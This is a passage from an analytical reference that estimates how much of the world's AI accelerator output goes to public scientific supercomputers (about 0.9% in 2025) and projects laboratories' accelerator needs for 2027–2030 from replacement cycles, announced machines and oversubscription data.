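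IDC reports that spending on AI infrastructure in the Middle East and Africa rose more than fivefold in a year, to $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and attributes the rise to state investment in the Gulf. Probably very little of that money went to scientific supercomputers, so the growth of sovereign AI is not a reliable indicator of spending on them.

El Capitan's MI300As would have cost $270–330 million, around 6% of the $5 billion or so that AMD earned from accelerators in 2024. Science's share of the whole accelerator market is far smaller. AMD doesn't report El Capitan's share in its accounts, and it can be calculated only because the size of the machine and the approximate price of its chips are public.

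Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) would be the most useful vendor to examine, since it built Frontier, El Capitan, Aurora, LUMI and Alps. It used to report HPC and AI as a separate business, but merged that business into its server division in its 2024 financial year. According to IDC, HPE sold $3.9 billion of servers in the last quarter of 2025, 3.1% of the world market, and most of those were ordinary machines for companies. Even a separate HPC and AI figure would now include servers for AI companies. Intersect360 Research (2025) reviewed suppliers including HPE, Dell and Supermicro in mid-2024 and found that all the major ones were selling well above forecast, mainly because of hyperscalers' demand for AI.

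Sales channels don't isolate spending on scientific machines either. About 53% of server revenue in late 2025 went to contract manufacturers that sell directly to their customers, chiefly hyperscalers, so scientific machines are mostly in the other 47%. But Dell and Supermicro, the two largest vendors in that group, both more than doubled their server revenue in a year by selling accelerated systems, while laboratories' budgets grew far more slowly.

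### Science on rented machines

Counting accelerators by user would also include those that researchers rent in the cloud, and Hyperion's data give an idea of how much researchers use them.

Nossokoff and Sorensen (2023) forecast cloud spending by sector in *The Evolution of HPC Includes Strong Use of Hybrid Cloud*, a Hyperion paper that IBM sponsored. For 2025 they expected $872 million from government laboratories, $408 million from weather services and $407 million from universities, together 16% of the $10.5 billion total. IBM sells cloud computing for HPC and had an interest in a high forecast, but the total was slightly below the $11.7 billion that Hyperion's later figures imply. Applying the 16% to this later total gives $1.9 billion for public science.

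Much of HPC cloud spending goes to storage and software. Hyperion expected 47% of the 2025 total to go to computing itself, which is about $0.9 billion. Assuming that half of that rents accelerators and that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, it would pay for about 20,000 H100s running all year.

Listed and unlisted scientific machines together held about 294,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so the rented chips would add about 7%. This would raise science's share of the world's stock from 1.5% to 1.6%.

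Snell's survey provides a check that doesn't involve prices. In it, universities ran an average of 8% of their HPC and AI work in public clouds and government bodies ran 7%, compared with 24% for companies. If accelerators follow the same pattern, renting would add about 8% to the accelerators that public science owns, almost the same as the estimate from spending.

If we add the defence sector, assume that all the computing money is spent on renting accelerators, and lower the price to $2 an hour, the estimate is much higher, at 74,000 H100s. Science's share of the stock would be about 1.8%.

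The effect on a single year's output is also small. Based on Hyperion's figure of 29.7% for cloud growth in 2025, researchers rented about 5,000 more H100s than the year before, compared with the 73,000 H100e that went into scientific machines. Falling rental prices would make the increase somewhat larger, since the same money would rent more chips.

Counting by user also removes some capacity from science's share, because companies use public machines. DigiFarm, an agricultural technology company, trained AI models on Finland's LUMI to find field boundaries in satellite images, according to Joseph and colleagues' November 2024 update. Oak Ridge sells half of Lux's time. No data exist on how much of the world's public capacity companies use, so the net change from counting users could be smaller than 7%, or negative.

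Scientists' use of commercial AI models is a bigger gap in the data. Joseph and colleagues' 2026 update reports that 94.8% of the HPC sites in a Hyperion study use AI or soon will. When a chemist asks a commercial chatbot to write simulation code, the work runs on an AI company's accelerators. The chemist's university pays for a subscription rather than computing time, so the spending probably doesn't appear in Hyperion's cloud figure either.

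Ownership will probably become a worse guide to who does science. The universities in Snell's survey expect to run 18% of their work in public clouds within five years, and the government bodies expect to run 21%. If they are right, a set-aside covering only machines owned by public bodies would miss about a fifth of the computing that public science uses.

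## A combined estimate, and how the share has changed

An estimated 73,000 H100e of 2025's output went to science based on a count of machines, or 189,000 based on spending. The two estimates must cover the same years and use the same definitions before they can be combined, and so far the spending estimate covers only 2025.

Extending the estimate to other years means applying the 2025 assumptions to Hyperion's server sales, which were $20.6 billion in 2023 and $25.4 billion in 2024 and are forecast to be $33.7 billion in 2026. The only assumption that changes is the price per unit of computing power. An H100e costs about $31,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024, roughly the price of an H100. The 2026 price of about $16,000 is the 2025 price adjusted for Epoch AI's figure of a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar. The broad version keeps every sector but counts only the traditional supercomputer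 vendors. Both versions ignore chips bought before 2023, which add little in 8-bit units.

The broad definition adds Eni's two machines and ExxonMobil's Discovery 6 to the machine count. The table was calculated for this reference, and its percentages are shares of the world total given in the second column.

| | World total (million H100e) | Machine count, narrow | Machine count, broad | Spending, narrow | Spending, broad |
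|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, 2025 | 13 | 73,000 (0.6%) | 77,000 (0.6%) | 189,000 (1.5%) | 356,000 (2.7%) |
| Flow, 2026 | 33 | 61,000 (0.2%) | 75,000 (0.2%) | 320,000 (1.0%) | 600,000 (1.8%) |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 20 | 294,000 (1.5%) | 301,000 (1.5%) | 430,000 (2.2%) | 820,000 (4.1%) |
| Stock, late 2026 | 53 | 355,000 (0.7%) | 375,000 (0.7%) | 750,000 (1.4%) | 1,420,000 (2.7%) |

A figure published since supports the world total for 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and a 65.5% share, which implies 4.5 million for all five makers. Adding the 9.2 million from the first three quarters gives 13.7 million for the year.

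The broad columns are the least reliable. The machine count includes only a few companies, and companies have even less reason than laboratories to submit a Linpack score. The spending figure errs in the opposite direction because it is an upper limit.

### Why the two methods drift apart

The two methods agree most closely in 2023 and 2024, when laboratories received their largest machines. For the two years together, the narrow count gives roughly 200,000 H100e and the spending method gives 243,000. The spending figure is somewhat low because it assumes every chip cost as much as an H100, while El Capitan's chips cost less than $7,500 each. Using their actual price would add about 35,000 H100e. The methods would then differ by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.6 in 2025 and about 5 in 2026.

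Some of the widening probably comes from an error in the spending method, which assumes that the public sector's share of Hyperion's market is 37% every year. But the US laboratories had finished paying for their exascale machines by 2025, and Snell expected grant cuts to hurt American universities. If companies supplied most of the market's recent growth, the public share has fallen. With a public share of 20%, the 2026 estimate drops from 320,000 H100e to about 170,000.

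The count also becomes less accurate over time, because its allowance for clusters below the TOP500's threshold is based mostly on machines older than the B300. It stops in November, whereas the spending figure covers all of 2026. No published data show how much of the gap comes from each figure, and both are probably wrong by a fair amount.

### The combined range

The combined central value is the geometric mean of the two narrow estimates, the square root of their product. It suits estimates compared by ratio because it is the same factor above the lower estimate as it is below the higher one. For 2025, it is about 117,000 H100e.

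**Science received about 0.9% of the accelerator computing power made in 2025, with a range of 0.4% to 2%.**

The lower end of the range, 0.4%, counts only the listed machines (51,000 H100e out of 13 million). The upper end, 2%, is the spending estimate with public purchases at the top of their range. Since the listed chips certainly exist, the true share could be below 0.4% only if world output were well above the central estimate. It could be above 2% only if several of the spending assumptions were too low at once.

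The same calculation for 2026 gives 0.4%, with a range of 0.1% to 1.3%. This estimate is weaker because it relies on a forecast of server sales and incomplete information about Equinox. The central estimate for the share of the stock is 1.8% at the end of 2025 and 1.0% at the end of 2026. Under the broad definition, the share of the 2025 flow rises to about 1.3%, which is probably too high because the broad spending figure probably is too.

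Excluding weapons laboratories changes the installed total more than it changes annual purchases. They hold about 57,000 of the 355,000 H100e in the late-2026 count, or a sixth, but bought almost nothing in 2025.

### How much one machine can change a year

The share in any single year depends heavily on whether a large machine arrived that year. The next table uses only the listed scientific machines, because the allowances for unlisted ones are spread smoothly across years and would hide this effect. The 2023 world total includes Aurora's Intel chips but otherwise covers only Nvidia and Google.

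| Year | Listed scientific machines (H100e) | Share of world output | Largest machine | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80,000 | 5.9% | Aurora | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 77,000 | 1.5% | El Capitan | 0.6% |
| 2025 | 51,000 | 0.4% | JUPITER | 0.2% |
| 2026, to November | 19,000 | 0.06% | HANGANG | 0.03% |

Each year's largest machine accounts for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the listed total. A country that negotiated its science quota using 2023 figures would reach a very different result from one that used 2025 figures.

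From 2023 to 2025, scientific supercomputers received 208,000 of the 19.5 million AI accelerators made, or 1.1%. The mean of the three yearly percentages is 2.6%, but the lower figure better describes where the chips went, because the mean gives 2023 the same weight as 2025, when factories made ten times as many.

The table also shows that the share falls whichever machine is left out. Without the largest one, it falls to about a third of the previous year's level in both 2024 and 2025, and to about a sixth of 2025's level in 2026.

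### The study that found 15%

One published figure is far above these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus, built from chips suitable for AI training, with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started running. They ran automated Google searches over consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the resulting 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They also added TOP500 entries, working out chip counts from core counts much as in the machine count above, and two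 Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China. They then cut the 825 entries to 470 by dropping planned machines, probable duplicates, doubtful reports and systems below the threshold.

This method finds only systems that someone has described publicly. A national laboratory announces its supercomputer and publishes the specification, while a cloud company may describe its largest cluster in a blog post and never mention its others. Pilz and colleagues compared their data with outside estimates of what companies own and found that it included 43% of Meta's chips, about 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's. It also included fewer than 4% of the TPUs that Google had made.

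*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts its dataset's coverage at 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Two of the paper's checks gave results in or near that range. The dataset's 1.2 million chips are 9–13% of the number produced, and its chips at eight large companies are 14–16% of those companies' reported holdings.

If the dataset contained every public machine, the public share of the world total would be its share of the dataset multiplied by the coverage:

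- at 10% coverage, 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%
- at 15% coverage, 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.3%
- at 20% coverage, 0.15 × 0.20 = 3.0%

The dataset must also be missing some public machines. If it contained only two-thirds of the total performance of public machines, each result would be 1.5 times as large, for a range of 2.3–4.5%.

The machine count for the start of 2025 falls inside that range, at 221,000 H100e in scientific machines out of a world stock of 6.7 million, or 3.3%. The absolute numbers are close too. Pilz and colleagues estimate that American systems have 850,000 H100e, three-quarters of the total, so their whole dataset comes to about 1.1 million, and 15% of that is 170,000. The dataset leaves out small university clusters because its 1% threshold had reached 2,000 H100e by March 2025.

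Pilz and colleagues would object to part of this. They concede that they probably cover government machines much better than company ones, but they believe the overall distribution in their data is "broadly representative". They argue that the shift from public to private ownership is too large for any plausible gap in coverage to explain, and they are surely right about its direction.

The 15% share seems too high for the world as a whole. It would put roughly a million H100e in public hands at the start of 2025, but known public machines have only around 200,000. Making up the difference would take about 18 unreported machines the size of El Capitan, the largest public machine in the data, which has about 44,600 H100e.

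The 15% is also slightly high for two smaller reasons. First, it is based on 16-bit performance, which doubles Frontier's weight, and counting each chip at its fastest precision raises the private share to about 85%. Second, it counts as public any machine that a government or university owns, whatever the machine is used for.

An estimate of the share from early 2025 quickly went out of date, because the world's stock of AI accelerators tripled that year while the counted stock in scientific supercomputers grew by only a third.

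### 2018, when two machines were a visible part of the market

In 2018 the US Department of Energy brought two supercomputers into service: Summit at Oak Ridge, for open research, and Sierra at Lawrence Livermore, for nuclear weapons work. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs and Sierra had 17,280, about 44,900 in total. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $2.93 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2019.

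Nobody published what the laboratories paid per chip, but the cost of Summit puts a limit on it. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the machine cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or $7,200 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the machine. They estimate that a server cost 1.69 times as much as its V100s and that networking added another 23%. Dividing $7,200 by 1.69 and then by 1.23 gives about $3,500 per GPU. They also cite reporting by The Next Platform that Oak Ridge got a discount of nearly half, and that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as national laboratories.

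At $3,500 each, the GPUs in Summit and Sierra cost about $157 million, or 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. At $5,000 each, the share is 8%. Because the laboratories paid less per chip than anyone else, their share of the chips was larger than their share of revenue. If other customers paid 1.5 to 2 times as much, the two machines took roughly 8–14% of the V100s Nvidia would have sold if all its data-centre revenue had come from them.

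This calculation has weaknesses. Nvidia started shipping the chips in 2017, and spreading them over two financial years with combined revenue of $4.86 billion lowers their share of revenue to 3–5%. The revenue also includes sales of cheaper chips and complete servers, but not Google's TPUs. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out every other laboratory and university that bought GPUs that year.

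Pilz and colleagues' 2019 figure gives a loose check. They have no worldwide coverage figure for that year, but their coverage of China stayed between 10% and 20% from 2020 to 2024. If they covered the same proportion of the world in 2019, their 60% would shrink to 6–12%, which is about the same as the estimate based on Summit and Sierra.

Two machines therefore accounted for perhaps 5% of spending on AI accelerators in 2018. In 2025, all the world's scientific supercomputers accounted for between 0.9% and 2.3%. The lower figure comes from the count, priced at $24,000 per H100e, and the higher figure comes from the spending estimate.

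### Why the share fell

The public sector's total AI computing power has grown by a factor of 1.8 a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, while the private sector's has grown by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, public capacity would grow 34-fold over six years and private capacity about 390-fold.

Better chips explain much of the growth in both public and company machines, so the difference in their growth rates comes mostly from spending. In Pilz and colleagues' data, performance per chip in leading machines grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Total performance grew by a factor of 1.9 a year in the leading public machines, which implies only about 20% more chips each year. In the largest company machines it grew by a factor of 2.7, which implies about 70% more.

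Individual machines follow the same pattern. Summit had 27,648 accelerators in 2018, and El Capitan had about 45,000 six years later. Over that time, the price of the largest American public machine rose from about $200 million to $600 million. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and had cost an estimated $7 billion.

Governments usually replace a supercomputer about every five years, with a budget approved by a legislature, while companies buy as much as they expect to sell. After 2022, companies expected to sell a lot. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, including networking equipment, reached $115.2 billion in the year to January 2025, 39 times its level in the year of Summit and Sierra. Over roughly the same period, annual spending on servers by government laboratories and universities rose from $3.9 billion to perhaps $9 billion.

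OpenAI, a single customer, shows how fast the denominator is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power OpenAI used rose from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. That increase of 1.3 million is 11 times the combined estimate for all scientific machines in 2025.

### The fewest new machines since 1993

The November 2026 TOP500 had 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the list, down from 45 a year earlier. That was the fewest since the ranking began in 1993.

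The organisers' explanation, which 翁 reports from the trade publication Network World, is that more and more new hardware goes into large AI clusters. They say growth has moved to "AI factories", and from capability systems, which run one enormous problem across the whole machine, to capacity systems, which run many smaller jobs side by side. Shilov (2026) makes the same link in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, describing AI data centres as absorbing the new hardware.

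This is plainly correct about where the chips go, but it doesn't explain why fewer laboratories installed machines. Companies can buy thirty times as many accelerators as before without any university buying fewer, unless they push up prices or take chips that universities had ordered. Several other explanations are at least as plausible.

There is little sign that the drop from 45 to 27 within a year happened because owners recently stopped submitting Linpack results. Most cloud companies never submitted, and most Chinese institutions had stopped by 2022. Owners do have reasons not to submit. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running the test as a distraction for privately held clusters, and Pilz and colleagues add that it takes machine time and engineers away from paying work.

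**Purchasing comes in waves.** The Next Platform blamed upgrade and funding cycles for the weak list of November 2025. The machines new to that list added 1.48 exaflops of peak performance, about half as much as those of June 2025 and little more than a third as much as those of November 2024, when El Capitan arrived. These cycles explain most of the swings in total performance, but they explain less of the change in the number of machines, because a national laboratory that skips a year removes only one entry from the list. Most of the 27 newcomers, and most of the missing ones, are mid-sized clusters whose owners don't buy on a shared schedule.

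The total performance of the new machines has stayed about the same. The 27 machines scored about 910 petaflops on Linpack, while the 45 machines of November 2025 probably scored around 970, if they reached two-thirds of their peak as Frontier does. Owners installed fewer but larger machines, and HANGANG and Lux supplied about 60% of the total.

**Nodes cost more.** This explanation fits the pattern best. A fixed grant buys fewer servers when each one costs more, and the newest chips give poor value on the TOP500's test, which measures double-precision performance. At Epoch's prices, a dollar buys about 1.3 gigaflops (billion operations per second) of double precision on an H100, 1.1 on a B200 and only 0.03 on a B300. Qualifying for the November list takes about 68 H100s, which cost around $1.8 million, or 2,200 B300s, which cost more than $90 million. A university that chooses the best chip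 for AI therefore drops off the list even if it spends ten times as much as before.

This explanation is the most likely one, but no one has tested it with purchase records. ServerNews interprets the same figures as a sign of a mature market, in which the leaders keep their places and most of the movement is near the bottom. That describes the list well enough but doesn't explain why buyers slowed down.

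The number of new scientific machines on the November list has little effect on the science share, whatever the reason for it. Apart from HANGANG and Lux, they add about 4,000 H100e, or 0.01% of 2026's output, so twice as many would have raised the share by only another hundredth of a percentage point. Most of the fall since 2018 came from the growth of data centres that have never submitted a score to the list.

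## How many accelerators science will need

A set-aside has to match what laboratories will need. Past purchases are only a partial guide to that need, because a single large machine can double a year's total. A forward estimate can use the machines due for replacement, the machines that governments have already ordered, and the computing time that researchers request but don't get. Adding all three would count some chips twice, because most new supercomputers replace old ones. The figures below are yearly averages for 2027 to 2030, calculated for this reference.

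### Replacing what exists

If machines last six years on average, laboratories have to replace a sixth of their stock each year to keep the same computing power. The stock in late 2026 is 355,000 H100e by the machine count and 750,000 by the spending method, with a geometric mean of 516,000.

Oak Ridge ran two large GPU supercomputers, Titan and Summit, for almost seven and almost six years before retiring them. Titan became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2012, and the laboratory shut it down on 1 August 2019 to free its floor space for Frontier (Oak Ridge Today). Summit was planned to run for five years, until the start of 2024. It ran longer because it was still the fourth fastest machine in the US, many scientists wanted time on it, and nobody needed the room yet (OLCF, *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement*, 2024). The extra year gave 108 projects more than 19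 million hours of computing time. Oak Ridge set Summit's shutdown for 15 November 2024.

In both cases the date depended on when the building was needed, and neither machine was worn out. New machines are planned to run for about five years. France's Alice Recoque has a budget of €554 million "over five years of operations", according to the French atomic energy commission (CEA), which will house it. Frontier opened in 2022 and its successor is due in 2028, which suggests a life of about six years. Japan's Fugaku may run for ten years, but it has no accelerators. The central estimate of a machine's life is six years, with a range of five to seven.

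| Service life | Stock from machine count (355,000) | Combined stock (516,000) | Stock from spending (750,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71,000 a year | 103,000 | 150,000 |
| 6 years | 59,000 | 86,000 | 125,000 |
| 7 years | 51,000 | 74,000 | 107,000 |

Actual retirements will be less even than this, because most of the computing power in the listed scientific machines arrived in 2023 and 2024. With a six-year life, Aurora would retire in 2029 and El Capitan in 2030, so most of the replacement would come at the end of the decade.

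Nvidia's Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e, so the central estimate of 86,000 H100e a year would take only 9,800 Rubins. But laboratories replace their machines with faster ones. Summit was worth about 1,700 H100e, and its successor, Frontier, is worth 7,400. Replacing existing capacity is therefore the minimum need, since it would give public science no more computing power than it has today.

### Machines already on order

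Governments have announced at least nine large machines for 2027 to 2030, in addition to the public-private ones at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Few of the announcements give a chip count, so most of the sizes below are estimates based on budgets or promised speed-ups.

The best evidence comes from Blue Lion, a supercomputer at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Its construction and first years of operation will cost about €250 million, according to *American IT Giants to Build Munich Supercomputer* (2025), from Germany's trade promotion agency, GTAI. *LRZ Adopts Nvidia Engines For €250 Million "Blue Lion" Supercomputer In 2027*, from the trade publication The Next Platform, assumes that about half of such a budget buys the chips and their memory, and estimates a price of around $50,000 for a package containing two Rubins, or about $2,800 per H100e. The article considers this suspiciously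 cheap, since the equivalent Blackwell package cost closer to $80,000 at the time.

A second price is based on the roughly $16,000 per H100e that laboratories paid in 2026. One more year of Epoch AI's 49% gain in performance per dollar would lower that to $10,700. The central price is the geometric mean of the two prices, $5,500. At that price, and at $1.15 to the euro, half of Blue Lion's budget would buy about 26,000 H100e. The two prices give a range of 13,000 to 51,000.

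The same method works for two more machines. Alice Recoque will use AMD's MI430X, a chip designed for both simulation and AI. CEA's *Exascale computing and Alice Recoque at TGCC* says that installation is under way and that users will get access in 2027. Half its budget would buy about 58,000 H100e, although five years of electricity and staff may leave less than half for chips. Discovery, Oak Ridge's successor to Frontier, will also use the MI430X, with four in each node. It will cost around $500 million (heise online's *Supercomputers*), which by this method would buy about 45,000 H100e. heise expected it to be running in late 2027 or early 2028, but OLCF now schedules deployment for 2028.

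Doudna, the next flagship at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is harder to size because its budget isn't available as a starting point. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer* promises more than ten times the performance of the current machine, Perlmutter, which has over 7,000 A100s (Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*). What that means in chips depends on the kind of performance:

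- Ten times Perlmutter's 8-bit speed would take only 22,000 H100e.
- Ten times its double-precision speed would take about 20,600 Rubins, or 181,000 H100e.
- Ten times its speed on programs that mostly wait for memory would take about 7,300 Rubins, or 64,000 H100e.

The last figure matters most because memory limits most of the scientific programs that Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled. According to vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, a Rubin reads memory about 2.4 times as fast as a Blackwell and does 4-bit arithmetic five times as fast. That means it reads memory nearly ten times as fast as an A100. So a laboratory that buys Rubins gains much more in H100e than in simulation speed. The Next Platform rated a Rubin at only about four H100s for Blue Lion's kind of work, less than half its 8.8 H100e.

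Berkeley has already received a test system for Doudna with 144 Blackwells (Berkeley Lab, 2026). The full machine will use Rubins, so it counts toward 2027.

Herder, in Stuttgart, should arrive in the second half of 2027. HLRS, the centre that will run it, expects it to have more than seven times the peak performance of its current machine, Hunter. Hunter has 752 MI300A chips, the type used in El Capitan. Seven times Hunter's 8-bit speed would be about 5,200 H100e, but that is probably too low, because 8-bit speed usually rises faster than double-precision speed from one generation to the next, so the central estimate is 10,000 H100e.

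Los Alamos National Laboratory has ordered three Rubin machines from HPE. NNSA (2026) announced Mission, for national security work, and Vision, for open science. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) describes the third, Veritas, which is meant for AI agents doing research. The estimate assumes that the three together match Discovery and arrive in 2027, which is a guess.

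FugakuNEXT, Japan's successor to Fugaku, is the largest. RIKEN is developing it with Fujitsu and Nvidia for operation around 2030, and its design target is 600 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Without sparsity that is 300 exaflops, or about 152,000 H100e. The low case assumes that Japan builds half of it.

| Machine | Country | Year counted | H100e, central | H100e, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
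| Alice Recoque | France | 2027 | 58,000 | 30,000–114,000 |
| Blue Lion | Germany | 2027 | 26,000 | 13,000–51,000 |
| Doudna | US | 2027 | 64,000 | 22,000–181,000 |
| Herder | Germany | 2027 | 10,000 | 5,000–15,000 |
| Mission, Vision and Veritas | US | 2027 | 45,000 | 23,000–89,000 |
| Discovery | US | 2028 | 45,000 | 23,000–89,000 |
| FugakuNEXT | Japan | 2030 | 152,000 | 76,000–152,000 |
| Total | | | 400,000 | 192,000–691,000 |

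The total averages 100,000 H100e a year over four years, but it covers only the flagships. The twelve largest listed machines hold 172,000 H100e, a third of the combined stock of 516,000. If flagships keep that share, all scientific machines will take about 300,000 H100e a year. Using the low and high figures for both the flagships and the stock gives a range of 100,000 to 750,000 a year. These purchases include replacements for older machines, since Doudna succeeds Perlmutter and Discovery succeeds Frontier.

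Much of the growth to 300,000 H100e a year comes from falling prices. The combined estimate for 2026 purchases is 140,000 H100e. If laboratories spent the same amount every year and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, they would buy an average of 420,000 H100e a year from 2027 to 2030. If the public share of the server market has fallen to 20%, as it may have, the same calculation gives 300,000. The announced machines therefore imply roughly flat or slightly falling budgets. The list is also short after 2028, probably because governments haven't yet announced most of the machines they will buy then.

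Rubin HPC, a version of the Rubin chip for scientific simulation that Nvidia plans to ship in 2028, could change these figures. It will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the ordinary Rubin, according to *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026). If the extra cores leave less space for the circuits that do 8-bit arithmetic, a laboratory that waits for this chip will need fewer H100e for the same science.

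### Time that researchers ask for and don't get

Most public supercomputing centers award free computing time through competitions, and the ratio of time requested to time awarded is the usual evidence that science needs more machines.

The best-known competition is INCITE, which allocates 60% of the available time on the Department of Energy's leadership machines. For 2026 it received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours and gave time to 75 projects (OLCF). Aurora has 10,624 nodes and Frontier about 9,600, so 60% of every hour in the year on both, plus the smaller Polaris, comes to about 109 million node-hours. This is an upper limit on the awards because machines have outages, and requests were 1.3 times as large. The ten projects that OLCF describes received about a million node-hours each. If all 75 received that much, the total would be 76 million, and requests would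 be 1.9 times the awards. The midpoint of the two ratios is about 1.6.

That is lower than for 2020, when requests were more than three times what the programme planned to award (Berkeley Lab). Frontier and Aurora helped lower the ratio, although requests have kept growing too. An earlier round that also ended with 75 awards drew only 108 proposals, for 103.5 million node-hours (HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*).

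Researchers in Australia requested nearly three times the supercomputer time available in the main national scheme for 2026, according to Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. That figure covers both ordinary processors and GPUs. In Pawsey's separate scheme for its partners, requests for GPUs were 1.4 times the capacity.

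Canada's figures are the most detailed, and the most useful because the country tripled its capacity between two competitions. Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) measures GPU time in reference GPU units (RGUs), which give faster chips more weight.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor capacity (core-years) | 232,560 | 700,192 |
| Processor time requested | 444,810 | 491,353 |
| Part of the request awarded | 43% | 84% |
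| GPU capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Part of the request awarded | 21% | 31% |

Tripling the capacity of ordinary processors nearly ended the shortage. Requests rose only 10%, so researchers had apparently been asking for about what they could use, even though the computing was free. GPU capacity grew by about 13,300 RGU-years, but requests grew by 19,900, so the gap widened even as the proportion awarded improved. The Alliance says that demand for AI has risen considerably, and that applicants find their GPU needs hard to estimate and usually request too much, then leave part of it unused.

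Applicants have good reasons to ask for more computing time than they need. The time is free, and a group that expects reviewers to cut its request can protect itself by inflating it. A team may also apply to several programmes for time to do the same work. INCITE deliberately invites large requests, and its *Call for Proposals* gives 500,000 to 2 million node-hours as the expected range for most awards.

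The ratio can also understate need, because it counts only people who apply. Canada's platform serves 5,843 faculty members, and 702 projects entered the 2025 competition. Some faculty members who don't apply need little computing, and some use leftover time, which requires no application. But the competition also excludes requests below a minimum size. When the Alliance raised that minimum in 2024, mainly to reduce the number of applications, it received 37 fewer. Others may not apply because their programs don't run on GPUs, because they can't wait months for a decision, or because they expect to lose.

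Nobody has measured how far these errors offset each other. The three GPU ratios are 1.4 for Pawsey's partner scheme, 1.6 for INCITE and 3.2 for Canada, and their geometric mean is 1.9. The central estimate rounds this to 2 and assumes that the two kinds of error are equal. Unused time in Canada suggests that padding is the larger error for requests already in the system, so 2 may overstate present need. It could still be too low for 2030 if demand for AI keeps rising.

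### Simulation and AI on public machines

The need for accelerators also depends on how much of the work is AI. No complete breakdown exists for the large public machines, but the ten INCITE projects that OLCF describes give a rough idea. Judging by their titles, five involve AI, and these received 4.4 million of the ten projects' 10.1 million node-hours, or 43%. The largest AI award, 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, is for models that would help design drugs that target RNA (INCITE (2026)).

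The split between machines is sharper. AI projects took about 80% of the Aurora time in this sample and none of the Frontier time. That fits the hardware, since Frontier's chips are weak in 8-bit arithmetic. The sample is small, though, and a press office chose it, probably with a preference for AI. Some projects also mix AI and simulation. One of the five uses AI to help predict how plasma behaves in fusion reactors, which is traditionally done by simulation.

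Wider use of AI in science could raise or lower the need for accelerators. A trained model can replace a simulation that needs much more computing, as AI weather models do. But when answers take less computing, scientists ask more questions. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's high-performance computing business, expects AI agents to start simulations to test their own ideas, and each agent could use far more computing than a person would. Nvidia would sell more chips if he is right, but the mechanism is plausible, and the Los Alamos laboratory is buying Veritas for this purpose.

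Laboratories that train their own models want the same chips as AI companies, and those chips have the most 8-bit speed per dollar. The more AI work scientists do on their own machines, the more H100e they will buy with the same budget, and the more directly they will compete with AI companies for the capped output of chips.

### Should public research get much more?

Advocates of expansion argue that AI has become a basic research tool and that universities can't afford it at the scale companies can. Canada acted on that argument when its Digital Research Alliance called the need for more AI computing "urgent" and made up to $40 million available for it in 2025–26 (*The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*). The Alliance values an RGU-year at $1,167, so the 30,000 RGU-years it turned down in 2025 would have cost about $35 million, including equipment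 and running costs, which is less than the maximum new funding.

The United States has been slower. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot that offered researchers time on public and company machines. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's capacity was equal to roughly 5,000 H100s. Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer supplied nearly all of the 29,000 GPUs that CSET counted, but it was due to be retired less than halfway through the pilot. When Congressman Frank Lucas asked how the agencies would fill the gap, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge replied that the Department of Energy had in effect donated the machine for several months, without extra funding (AIP).

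The National Science Foundation was then planning to spend up to $35 million on a centre to run the programme, and Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale version despite support in both parties (FedScoop). The foundation has since made the award, which mostly pays for a portal, training and user support, with little going to computing.

Sceptics can point to that choice. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, by Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, argues that the number of GPUs was never the pilot's main limit. The pilot served 900 teams without dedicated staff, a single portal or a support desk. If so, more chips would sit idle until universities hired people to help researchers use them. The unused GPU time in Canada also supports this argument. Accelerators lose their value quickly, so a government that buys too many can't save them for later. Renting a few thousand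 for a year may suit a research group better than waiting for a national machine.

These objections are strong reasons not to buy a great deal at once, but weaker reasons to stay at the planned level. Canada's processors show that public capacity can catch up with demand, and support staff cost little compared with the machines. A cap would also weaken the argument for renting, because researchers would have to rent from companies that were short of chips too.

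Some advocates want a larger public machine that could train models as big as the leading companies' models. Oversubscription ratios can't measure the need for such a machine, because researchers can only apply for time on machines that exist. A machine the size of Solstice with Rubin chips would provide 880,000 H100e. If it were replaced every six years, it would add about 150,000 H100e a year to demand.

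### Three levels of yearly need

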